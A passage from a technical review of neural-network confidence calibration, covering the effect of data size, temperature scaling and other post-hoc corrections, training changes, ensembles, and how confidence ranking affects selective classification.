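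The versions also differed in how long they trained. Each made four passes through its training set, so the version with 143 rows received 12 weight updates and the version with 2,818 rows received 160. Short training can limit the growth of the logits and so hide the overconfidence that a small data set would otherwise cause. As a control, Khan and Misri retrained the model on two of the smaller sets for about 160 updates.

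| Training rows | Passes | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 54 | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 20 | 80.6% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9% | 7.0% |

With 143 rows, the longer training raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%. It raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. When the number of updates is equal, ECE is lower with more rows, but only by about a fifth for each doubling.

Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the amount of data. With equal passes, the model trained on the small set gets fewer updates, and with equal updates, it sees the same 143 rows 54 times. An engineer who trains until accuracy stops improving would probably stop somewhere between the two.

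Most sizes had only one run, and the two runs with 564 rows had ECEs of 5.3% and 3.0%, so the small differences in the first table mean little. A language model wrote the messages and their labels, so the results do not cover human labels or real customers. After each run, Laya's training program corrects confidence by dividing the logits by temperatures, which it fits on a tenth of the rows. With 143 rows, it had only 14 cases to fit them on. All the ECEs include this correction, so a poor fit could account for part of the 20.6%.

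More data did not improve the calibration of a much simpler classifier either. On the same rows, the accuracy of logistic regression based on the frequencies of words and letter sequences rose from 52.6% to 85.9%, while its ECE rose from 12.3% to 15.9%. The final error rate was 14.1%, and overconfidence cannot contribute more than the error rate to ECE, so some of the final ECE must come from underconfidence.

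People who need many labels often settle for cheap ones, which can be wrong. Wrong labels can cause underconfidence, as Zhao and colleagues found. When Khan and Misri replaced about a tenth of the labels in the full set at random, accuracy hardly changed and ECE was 6.4%, but Laya became underconfident by 4.6 points. With 40% wrong labels, it was underconfident by 24.3 points. Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on the same corrupted rows, so their experiment cannot separate the wrong labels' effect on the network from their effect on the temperature correction.

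### Larger pretraining sets

Pretraining can improve calibration substantially. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) compared pretrained image networks with networks trained from scratch. It used an error measure similar to ECE that squares the gaps before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight. Pretraining cut this error by more than half on every data set, in one case from 6.4 to 2.9. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared a pretrained Vision Transformer with one of the same design trained from scratch, and attributed the better calibration to pretraining rather than size.

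The evidence is less consistent on whether a larger pretraining set is better. In *Plex* (2022), image models pretrained on JFT, a very large Google dataset, were consistently better calibrated than models pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21K. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) also found that models with larger pretraining sets had lower ECE on test images that differed from those used for fine-tuning.

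However, two datasets differ in content as well as size, and engineers often train for longer on the larger one. To isolate the effect of size, Minderer and colleagues pretrained networks from the ResNet-based family on random subsets of JFT and ImageNet-21K, keeping the number of training steps fixed. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the size of the pretraining set had little consistent effect on calibration error.

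This test isolates the effect of size better, but it covers only one family of networks and familiar test images. A larger pretraining set could still improve calibration on unfamiliar images, as the 2023 study found.

The method of pretraining can matter too. *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (2023) compared pretraining on labelled images with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels. Fine-tuning on more medical images clearly improved performance under both methods. In tests on images of eye disease, the self-supervised networks were significantly better calibrated at every size of training set.

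### Rare and missing kinds of case

Collecting more data at random is a slow way to cover rare cases. Research on language models gives an idea of how slow it can be, though it concerns a different kind of calibration. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared a model's average surprise at human text with its average surprise at text it had written. The second average is the model's entropy, and by the paper's definition a model is calibrated if the two averages match.

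A classifier's confidence applies to one answer, which is either right or wrong, while entropy calibration applies to whole texts, here up to 1,024 tokens long, in which no single token has to be right. Errors also build up in these texts, because each odd token becomes part of the input for the next. Before any training to follow instructions, the models had too much entropy, which corresponds to underconfidence.

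In a simplified theory, Cao and colleagues suppose that a model goes wrong after producing a token that appeared only once in its training data. With *m* training tokens, the chance of this is proportional to *m* raised to the power 1/α − 1, where α measures how steeply frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. The value of α was about 1.1 for a collection of stories and 1.5 for computer code, which gives exponents of about −0.10 and −0.33. Reducing the error tenfold would then take 10 billion times as much data for stories and about 1,000 times as much for code.

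Their measurements on models with up to about 70 billion weights were fairly close to this. Newer model families had exponents of around −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code, compared with around 0 and −0.2 for older ones. But these exponents describe the effect of model size, so using them to estimate data requirements assumes that data grows in proportion to model size.

If the gap halved with each doubling of the data, an exponent of −1, a tenfold reduction would need ten times as much data. The Laya runs with equal updates give an exponent of about −0.36, so the same reduction would need nearly 600 times as much, though this estimate is based on only three dataset sizes.

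Progress is slow in the theory because new data keep including rare items not seen before, and a classifier can face the same difficulty. If one case in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a random set of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. It takes about a million random cases to get 100 of that kind, but someone who searches for them deliberately may need to label only a few hundred cases.

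In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, exposure to images of classes outside the task also improved calibration on shifted images, regardless of model size. The same experiments showed a trade-off between calibration on shifted images and on familiar ones.

No training set covers every possible input. Lane cites an argument that the piecewise-linear functions in most modern networks are a core reason for overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. A network trained on more data still uses those functions.

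### A verdict on each kind of data

More labelled cases of the same kind can reduce the overconfidence that comes from poorly estimated weights, if the network and the number of updates stay the same. In the Laya experiment the reduction was much slower than the theory predicts, and in the lensing experiment it was undetectable. Engineers with more data also tend to train larger networks for longer, which often counteracts this reduction. More data improves accuracy more dependably. Confidence usually rises too, so an old threshold will probably let more cases through without human help after retraining, and the operator needs to test it again.

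There is good evidence that pretraining improves calibration. The case for choosing a larger pretraining set over a smaller one is weak when future inputs resemble the fine-tuning data, and somewhat stronger when they do not.

Adding examples of the kinds of input missing from the training data is the most direct way to correct confident errors on those kinds. If someone knows what is missing, these examples help more than a much larger random sample, but they give little protection against kinds that nobody thought to collect.

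## Temperature scaling and other calibration methods

Collecting more labelled cases to reduce overconfidence is slow and sometimes fails. A quicker method is post-hoc calibration, which leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. This requires a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training. The most widely used form of post-hoc calibration, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number.

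### Temperature scaling step by step

Guo and colleagues, who knew of no earlier use of the technique for calibration, described it in 2017. It works as follows.

1. Set aside a calibration set before training.
2. Train the network on the remaining cases, then freeze its weights.
3. Run the frozen network on the calibration set and record the logits.
4. Find the positive number *T*, called the temperature, that gives the lowest mean cross-entropy loss on the calibration set when it divides every logit.
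5. In use, divide all logits by *T* before applying softmax.

probability of a class = exp(its logit ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ *T*) over all classes

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 6, 2 and 1.

| *T* | Logits after division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 4, 2 | 99.96% |
| 1 | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0.5 | 82.1% |
| 4 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 60.4% |

The same class has the highest probability in every row, so temperature scaling never changes the network's answers or accuracy. It does affect whether a system with a fixed threshold asks for help. At a threshold of 0.95, the system would act on this answer with *T* = 1 and ask a person with *T* = 2. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which is the right correction for an underconfident model such as the one Nandakishore tested.

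The same loss that makes a network overconfident in training can correct the overconfidence when used to fit the temperature, because the network has not memorized the calibration cases. In the earlier two-class example, the logit gap was 6 on every new case but the best gap was 2.2, so the fitted temperature would be 6 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.7. Confidence would fall from 99.75% to 90%, which matches the accuracy.

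Finding *T* is easy because the loss has only one minimum when plotted against 1/*T*. Guo and colleagues needed about ten search steps, which took a fraction of a second.

### Why one number is often enough

Guo and colleagues compared the ECE of temperature scaling with that of two more flexible methods. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a number specific to that class, then adds another. Matrix scaling also lets every class's logit influence every other class, so a high logit for "wolf" could lower the probability of "dog".

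| Network and data | Classes | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 200 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.0% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1,000 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no result |

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and dataset. It had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of six methods in ten of them, and it lowered ECE in all but one, a set of news articles on which ECE was already below 1%. On CIFAR-100, it removed 92% of the ResNet's calibration error by adjusting a single number. Vector scaling can learn a different multiplier for each of the 100 classes, but the ones it learned were nearly identical.

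One explanation is that late training mostly multiplies all the logits by a growing factor, which a single division can undo.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that temperature scaling can remove all of a classifier's calibration error. Their proof covers a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose features follow bell curves of the same shape around opposite centres. For each direction of the weight vector, there is one length at which the classifier is perfectly calibrated. If a direction has an error rate of 16%, that length is 2, in units that allow for the spread of the features. If training has produced a weight vector of length 4 in that direction, a temperature of 2 corrects the calibration completely.

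This holds even if the weights point in a slightly wrong direction. The classifier then makes more errors than it needs to, but its rescaled confidence accounts for them. If one class is more common than the other, the correction also needs an offset. Real logits do not follow bell curves exactly, which is one reason an ECE of 1% or 2% remains in the table.

Matrix scaling can make any adjustment that temperature scaling can, but it did poorly on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 calibration photographs to fit them. For the bird dataset, they had 2,897 photographs to fit 40,200 parameters. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, compares matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer to the network. Such a layer can overfit the calibration set as the network overfit the training set, which makes the classifier overconfident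 again. With ten classes, matrix scaling has only 110 parameters, and it worked almost as well as the other methods.

### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Three older methods were designed for problems with two classes.

**Platt scaling**, from 1999, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another:

new probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* × logit + *b*)))

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling in which *b* is zero and *a* is 1/*T*. The offset *b* matters when a classifier overestimates the probability of one class, for instance because it was trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients but is used on patients who are mostly healthy. Platt scaling has only two numbers to fit, so it needs few calibration cases and is a sensible first choice for two classes.

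**Histogram binning** sorts the calibration cases into groups by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome in its group. If 500 calibration cases have a predicted probability of pneumonia between 0.9 and 1, and 430 of those patients have it, every later prediction in that range becomes 0.86. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error, and anyone can check a group by counting. But it erases differences within a group, so a threshold can no longer separate a 0.91 from a 0.99.

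**Isotonic regression** determines the groups from the data by fitting a step function that never decreases as the original probability rises. Suppose five calibration cases, in order of rising probability, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the method merges those two cases and gives both their average. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

In the example, the method assigned a probability of 100% based on only two cases, and one later error at that probability would make the cross-entropy loss infinite. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) describes isotonic regression as more flexible than temperature scaling but more variable when the calibration set is small. Isotonic regression is preferable when there are many calibration cases and a single multiplier cannot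 correct the pattern of error.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports an audit of five classifiers that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. The classifiers were combinations of decision trees, not neural networks. Isotonic regression was the best correction for four of the five. Giving extra weight to the rarer class in training had pushed the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, and temperature scaling failed to correct them. Platt scaling halved the expected calibration error of the two worst-calibrated models but slightly worsened models that were already well calibrated.

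To use any of these methods with more than two classes, engineers usually fit one correction per class ("dog or not dog") and rescale the results to sum to one. This can change which class ranks first, and Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning and isotonic regression tended to lower accuracy in this way. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, ECE was 2.66% with histogram binning, 4.99% with isotonic regression and 1.26% with temperature scaling. On photographs of cars, however, histogram binning did better than temperature scaling (1.74% against 2.35%).

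### Newer comparisons

Matrix scaling failed for lack of data, so a natural repair is to use its extra parameters only when there is enough data to fit them. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) first apply temperature scaling, then fit the multipliers, the offsets and the influences between classes, with a separate penalty on the size of each group. The penalties grow with the number of classes and shrink as the calibration set grows. With few cases, the extra parameters stay close to zero and the method amounts to temperature scaling.

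They tested it on 1,365 combinations of models and data tables, where *k* is the number of classes. A negative change is an improvement.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Mean change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.015 |
| Vector scaling | 2*k* | −0.005 |
| Vector scaling with penalties | 2*k* | −0.017 |
| Matrix scaling | *k*(*k* + 1) | +0.064 |
| Matrix scaling with penalties | *k*(*k* + 1) | −0.021 |
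| Isotonic regression, one fit per class | varies | +0.189 |

More flexible methods gave worse results without penalties but better results with them, and the structured matrix method was the only one that beat every other by a statistically significant margin. Isotonic regression scored poorly because it sometimes assigns probabilities of zero, which can make the measure infinite. On a measure that cannot become infinite, it was about as good as temperature scaling.

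Structured matrix scaling barely improves on temperature scaling for the image networks that made temperature scaling famous. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the 110-layer ResNet's loss by 0.602, and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608. For LeNet, an old five-layer network, the reductions were 0.134 and 0.273. LeNet was not very overconfident, so temperature scaling's single multiplier had less to correct, and most of the remaining errors differed from class to class.

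*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on data tables and images. It ranks methods by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. It does not rank them by ECE because ECE can be close to zero for useless predictions, as with the program that always answered "cat". Post-hoc corrections cannot add information about the input, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

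Structured matrix scaling ranked first for problems with more than two classes. On images, it beat about 95% of the other methods in an average experiment, while the uncorrected network beat fewer than 20%. For two classes, Platt scaling on the logits and two similar methods with slightly more flexible curves ranked highest. Methods that group predictions, such as histogram binning, often lowered ECE but made the predictions worse.

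For older types of model on tabular data with two classes, no method consistently did better than leaving the model's outputs unadjusted. Post-hoc calibration helps most when a network starts out badly overconfident, as the image networks did.

Structured matrix scaling and one of the top methods for two-class problems come from the same team as the benchmark. The predictions and code are public, so others can check the ranking. The benchmark does not cover language models, and its measure uses the probabilities of all classes, whereas a confidence threshold uses only the highest.

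### Changing the training

Engineers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. This avoids the need for a calibration set, but it is harder to correct by the right amount, because nothing in the procedure measures how overconfident the network is on new cases.

**Label smoothing** limits the logit gap by lowering the training target for the correct class. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet image networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best-calibrated networks were trained with some smoothing. After temperature scaling, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of image corruption tested.

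Their explanation is that label smoothing lowers confidence much as a temperature does, but by an amount chosen in advance. For calibration, they recommend training without label smoothing and rescaling afterwards. Smoothing can still be worth using for accuracy.

**Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the network gets better at a case:

focal loss = −(1 − *p*)^γ × ln *p*

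Here *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and γ is a setting, often 2. Focal loss improved calibration in the experiment of Mukhoti and colleagues, but it is not generally lowest at the true probability. Suppose a network has unlimited data on a kind of case where one answer is right 90% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives that answer a probability of 90%, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 69%. This pull towards underconfidence counteracts the overconfidence that comes from memorizing limited data, but it may not cancel it exactly.

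In 2021, Wang, Feng and Zhang examined changes to the training loss. According to Berta and colleagues' summary, these changes improved calibration before post-hoc correction but not after it. This agrees with the label smoothing experiment and weakens the case for either technique when a calibration set is available.

**Mixup** trains the network on blends of training examples. It might combine 70% of a cat picture with 30% of a dog picture, pixel by pixel, and set the target at 70% cat and 30% dog. A network that is almost certain about every input does badly on these blends, so mixup limits the network's confidence on inputs that fall between training examples as well as on the examples themselves.

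Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, tested mixup on two artificial classes, each a cloud of points in 300 dimensions. When the clouds were far apart, mixup had an ECE of 11.6%, compared with 4.1% for ordinary training with temperature scaling. When the clouds overlapped heavily, mixup's ECE was 19.5%. Blending five points at a time instead of two cut this to 10.2%, but raised the ECE for the well-separated clouds to 19.8%. The best number of points to blend therefore depends on how much the classes overlap, which engineers seldom know. Blending more points also takes more computation. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training made fewer errors than mixup.

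Berta and colleagues instead propose using training to improve accuracy and post-hoc calibration to correct confidence. They split the loss on new cases into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible correction of the probabilities would remove. The rest is refinement error, which reflects how well the network distinguishes the classes.

The two parts are usually lowest at different times in training. Engineers commonly keep the version of a network with the lowest loss on held-out cases, which is a compromise between the two.

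The remedy is to apply temperature scaling after every pass through the training data, then keep the version and temperature that give the lowest loss after scaling. This usually means training past the point where the unscaled loss starts to rise. In tests with two image networks on three collections of photographs, this method gave a lower test loss than the usual way of choosing a version followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most of 65 data tables with at least 10,000 rows, though results on smaller tables were noisier. The only extra work is fitting a temperature after each pass. Of all the changes to training described here, this one has the best evidence of a benefit that remains after temperature scaling.

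### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. If three of five networks give class A a probability of 99% and the other two give it 1%, the ensemble gives it 59.8%. Each network's probability is close to 0 or 100%, so only the disagreement between them shows that the case is hard.

An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever the members' top classes differ. An ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members. Both effects reduce overconfidence. In the buckling experiments, extra data lowered the ECE of ensembles more steadily than that of single networks. But an ensemble remains overconfident on cases that all its members misclassify in the same way.

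If the members of an ensemble are already well calibrated, averaging their predictions makes the ensemble underconfident. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues reported in 2021 that combining ensembles with data augmentation techniques such as mixup can harm calibration. It therefore makes sense to average first and then fit a temperature to the result. The main drawback of ensembles is that five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

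Bayesian methods average a network's predictions over all plausible weights. Clarté and colleagues found this average to be calibrated in their problem, but computing it exactly is infeasible for a large network, so engineers approximate it.

The approximation that takes the least computation uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Guo and colleagues describe a proposal by Gal and Ghahramani to leave dropout on after training, run each input through the network many times and average the answers. This needs only one trained network, but thirty passes per input take about thirty times as long as one. The passes also share most of their weights, so their answers can differ less than those of separately trained networks.

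### Where rescaling falls short

A temperature fitted on a small calibration set can be inaccurate because of sampling error. In the two-class example with equal logit gaps, temperature scaling sets the confidence equal to the network's accuracy on the calibration set. If the true accuracy is 90%, the typical error in that figure is 4.2 percentage points with 50 cases and 0.4 points with 5,000.

A network that is right 90% of the time has a 23% chance of making no errors on 14 cases, the number used in the smallest Laya run. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. Berta and colleagues guard against this by adding a small allowance for errors that the sample may have missed.

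Published results often use far more calibration cases than a small project could label. Guo and colleagues used 25,000 for ImageNet, and Minderer and colleagues used 10,000. The number can also differ between methods in the same comparison. In *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020), most methods used 1,000 cases, but matrix scaling with a penalty used all 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and all 25,000 for ImageNet.

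A single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same network. Suppose half of a two-class network's answers have a confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other half have a confidence of 73% and an accuracy of 85%. The temperature that minimizes the loss is 1.4. It lowers the first half's confidence to 94%, closer to its accuracy, but lowers the second half's to 67%, further from its accuracy. ECE therefore rises from 10% to 11% even though the loss falls. Isotonic regression could correct both halves because their confidences differ.

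No post-hoc method can distinguish two kinds of case if the network's outputs are the same for both. Chidambaram and Ge studied one example, overlapping classes, where the same input could belong to either of two classes.

A network that has memorized its training cases can be as confident in regions where only 50% accuracy is possible as it is elsewhere. If half of all cases lie in those regions and the network is always right on the rest, its overall accuracy is 75%, and temperature scaling would set every confidence to 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) would then be zero, even though confidence would be 25 points too high inside those regions and 25 points too low outside them.

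Chidambaram and Ge proved that for networks of this kind, even the best possible temperature leaves a large error, which grows with the number of classes. Their error measure covers the probabilities of all the classes. With 100 classes, for example, a temperature can correctly lower the top class to 50% in a region where two classes overlap, but it spreads the other 50% evenly over the remaining 99, so the only other plausible class gets about 0.5%. This matters to a doctor who wants to know the second most likely diagnosis, but less to a system that uses only the highest probability.

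Chidambaram and Ge's experiment is poor evidence of how badly a correctly fitted temperature performs, although their theorem does not depend on it. As the two artificial clouds moved together, the ECE after temperature scaling rose from 4% to 47%. But the mean loss at the greatest overlap was 4.3, and a very high temperature would have reduced it to 0.69 by bringing the probability of each of the two classes to 50%. A search that worked properly could not have stopped so far from the minimum. Chidambaram and Ge followed the method of Guo and colleagues, and Berta and colleagues discovered that the published code for that method sometimes failed to find the best temperature. This fault, which has since been repaired, may well explain much of the 47%.

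Even after rescaling, ECE tends to be too low when the groups are wide. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* reports an image classifier whose true calibration error was at least twice the estimate, even though Platt scaling had already been applied. Its measured error kept rising as the groups became narrower. A rescaled network can produce any value between 0 and 1, so no finite number of groups is sure to reveal all of its error.

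Histogram binning avoids the problem by producing only a few different values, each of which a tester can check. But for 100 possible values and an error of 0.02, it needs about 250,000 calibration cases, ignoring constant factors. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proposes a hybrid that first fits a smooth curve, as Platt scaling does, and then replaces the values in each group with their average. The hybrid needs only about 2,600 cases for the same target, because points on a curve vary much less than right and wrong answers do. With 100 groups, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as large on ImageNet.

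Grouping cases by confidence loses the detail within each group, and the *CalArena* results suggest that this loss matters. With 100 groups of equal size, the loss is small for most purposes, but the top group then holds the most confident 1% of cases, and a threshold cannot separate cases within a group.

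## Why calibrated confidence can still miss the errors

A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right only 40% of the time and has an ECE of 40%, because it reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Yet an investor who ignores Model B's predictions below 0.5 never acts on a wrong one, whereas no threshold can separate the 5% of Model A's predictions that are wrong from the rest.

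### Ranking and the risk-coverage curve

Model B is better than Model A at ranking, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 50% for Model A and 100% for Model B. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any correction that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

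A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at each threshold, showing how well the confidence ranking separates right answers from wrong ones. At 100% coverage, the risk is the classifier's overall error rate. A useless ranking gives a flat curve, because deferring cases removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. If the ranking is perfect, the risk stays at zero until coverage exceeds the classifier's accuracy. In the earlier invented example, a classifier with 90% accuracy had a selective risk of 6% at 70% coverage, where a useless ranking would have given 10% and a perfect one 0%.

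Real curves can come close to the ideal. Galil and colleagues show one for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the risk falls from about 5% at full coverage to about 0.5% at 80% coverage.

They also plotted curves for ImageNet classifiers, and two of these show that a network's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases it keeps. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a Vision Transformer. But no threshold brings EfficientNet-V2-XL above 95% accuracy on the cases it keeps, because too many of its most confident answers are wrong. The Vision Transformer exceeds 95% whenever it keeps fewer than half of the cases, so an operator who can tolerate at most one error in twenty would have to choose it despite its lower overall accuracy.

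EfficientNet-V2-XL also does better on the usual one-number summary of the curve, the average selective risk over all coverages (AURC). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes a different average, which can be read as the average risk of an undetected failure. Using it substantially changed the rankings of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. An operator who knows roughly what coverage the system will have doesn't need an average and can read the risk at that coverage from the curve.

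### What temperature scaling does to the order

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap ÷ *T*))

Temperature scaling keeps all cases in the same order of confidence, because a larger gap gives a higher confidence at any temperature *T*. If the system defers the least confident 30% of cases, it defers the same ones before and after scaling.

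With a fitted temperature of 2, a system that keeps its threshold at 95% will defer more cases and make fewer unsupervised errors. The operator could get exactly the same result without scaling by raising the threshold on the original confidence to 99.7%, so the drop in errors doesn't show that scaling improved the selection.

With three or more classes, the order can change.

| Logits | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
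|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 96.5% | 78.7% |
| 3, 0, −10 | 95.3% | 81.7% |

At low temperatures, the order depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is 4 in the first row and 3 in the second. At high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, which is 2.7 in the first row and 5.3 in the second. The two rows swap order at a temperature of about 1.44.

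Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such swaps affect a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because the logits have to be finely tuned for two cases to have equal confidence at the fitted temperature. This understates the effect, because two cases change order if they have equal confidence at any temperature between 1 and the fitted one. Still, a swap changes the errors above the threshold only if it moves a wrong answer across the threshold, and they found little change in their experiments.

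Some other corrections disrupt the order of predictions by confidence more. Rabanser and Papernot cite 2024 experiments in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered AUROC.

If confidence is calibrated, a threshold of 95% means that at most 5% of the kept answers should be wrong. Without calibration, the operator has to count errors on labelled cases to find out what error rate that threshold gives. Either way, the ranking of answers by confidence determines how many errors the system makes at a given coverage.

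### The gap between a real system and an ideal one

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier, one that may defer, with an ideal that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and its coverage is *c*, the ideal accuracy on the kept cases is:

- 100% if *c* is at most *a*;
- *a* ÷ *c* if *c* is larger, because the system then has to keep some wrong answers.

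The gap is this ideal minus the actual accuracy on the kept cases. In the invented example, the ideal at 70% coverage is 100% and the actual accuracy is 94%, so the gap is 6 points. At 95% coverage, even the ideal is only 94.7%.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the gap, made of five terms.

- Noise in the answers. If experts would split 70 to 30 over a scan, the best possible answer is still wrong 30% of the time by their labels.
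- Limits of the model. A small network may get a case wrong that a better network would get right.
- Ranking error. Suppose someone knew each answer's true chance of being right and kept the best 70% on that basis. This term is the accuracy of those cases minus the accuracy of the 70% that the system really keeps.
- Sampling error. A gap measured on a limited number of test cases is partly chance. This term halves when the number of test cases quadruples.
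- Practical faults, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift.

The theorem's five terms overlap, so they do not divide the gap into separate parts. For example, a larger network is usually better at both answering and ranking. The printed formula for the model's limits also does not match its description. With classes labelled 0 and 1, the formula gives zero for a classifier that always answers 1, however often that answer is wrong.

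One step in the proof splits the gap exactly into the part that would remain under the best possible ranking and the part due to ranking error. Suppose that in the invented example, someone who knew each answer's true chance of being right could find 7,000 cases with only 140 errors, an error rate of 2%. Then 2 of the 6 points come from noise, which no ranking can remove, and the other 4 are ranking error. If every input had one certain answer, the whole gap would be ranking error.

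Rabanser and Papernot varied these sources of error separately. They compared a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, and the larger networks came closer to the ideal curve. To study noise, they used CIFAR photographs that several people had labelled. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on the photographs that people disagreed about most.

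They then compared ways of computing confidence on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling substantially lowered the ECE of all three designs but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, slightly improved both. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most.

### Can calibration make ranking worse?

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that methods that improve calibration often make errors harder to detect. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ordinary training and five methods meant to reduce overconfidence, and repeated each run three times. These are the averages for a 110-layer ResNet under ordinary training and three of those methods. "Errors kept" is the share of wrong answers that stay above a threshold set to keep 95% of the right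 ones.

| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Errors kept, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 45.9% | 84.2% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 41.2% | 84.0% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 44.8% | 82.9% |

Mixup lowered this network's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered its AUROC by almost 4 points. Focal loss lowered ECE to 1.6% and barely reduced AUROC. Label smoothing produced the worst confidence ranking on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the selective risk, averaged over all coverages, from 1.0% to 2.5%.

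Zhu and colleagues argue that this happens because these methods bring average confidence into line with accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Label smoothing, for instance, made the confidence ranges of right and wrong answers overlap more. However, the "errors kept" column shows that mixup and label smoothing were no worse than ordinary training at that lenient threshold, so the damage must lie at stricter thresholds, among the more confident answers. It might not affect a system that defers only a few cases, but it would affect one that acts only on its most confident answers.

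Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which made error detection slightly worse when they fitted the temperature on held-out cases. Even the best temperature, which they chose using the test labels, barely improved error detection.

Galil and colleagues reached a different conclusion about temperature scaling after testing 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They found that temperature scaling usually raised AUROC, and they recommend it for ranking as well as calibration. But the networks that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1, which correct overconfidence, tended to get worse.

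This difference largely reconciles the two results. Zhu and colleagues' networks were overconfident, so their fitted temperatures were presumably above 1, where Galil and colleagues also found losses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes rather than 10 or 100, which leaves more room for cases to change order. Zhu and colleagues' largest losses came from changes to training, which produce a different network with different answers, while rescaling a finished network can help or hurt much less.

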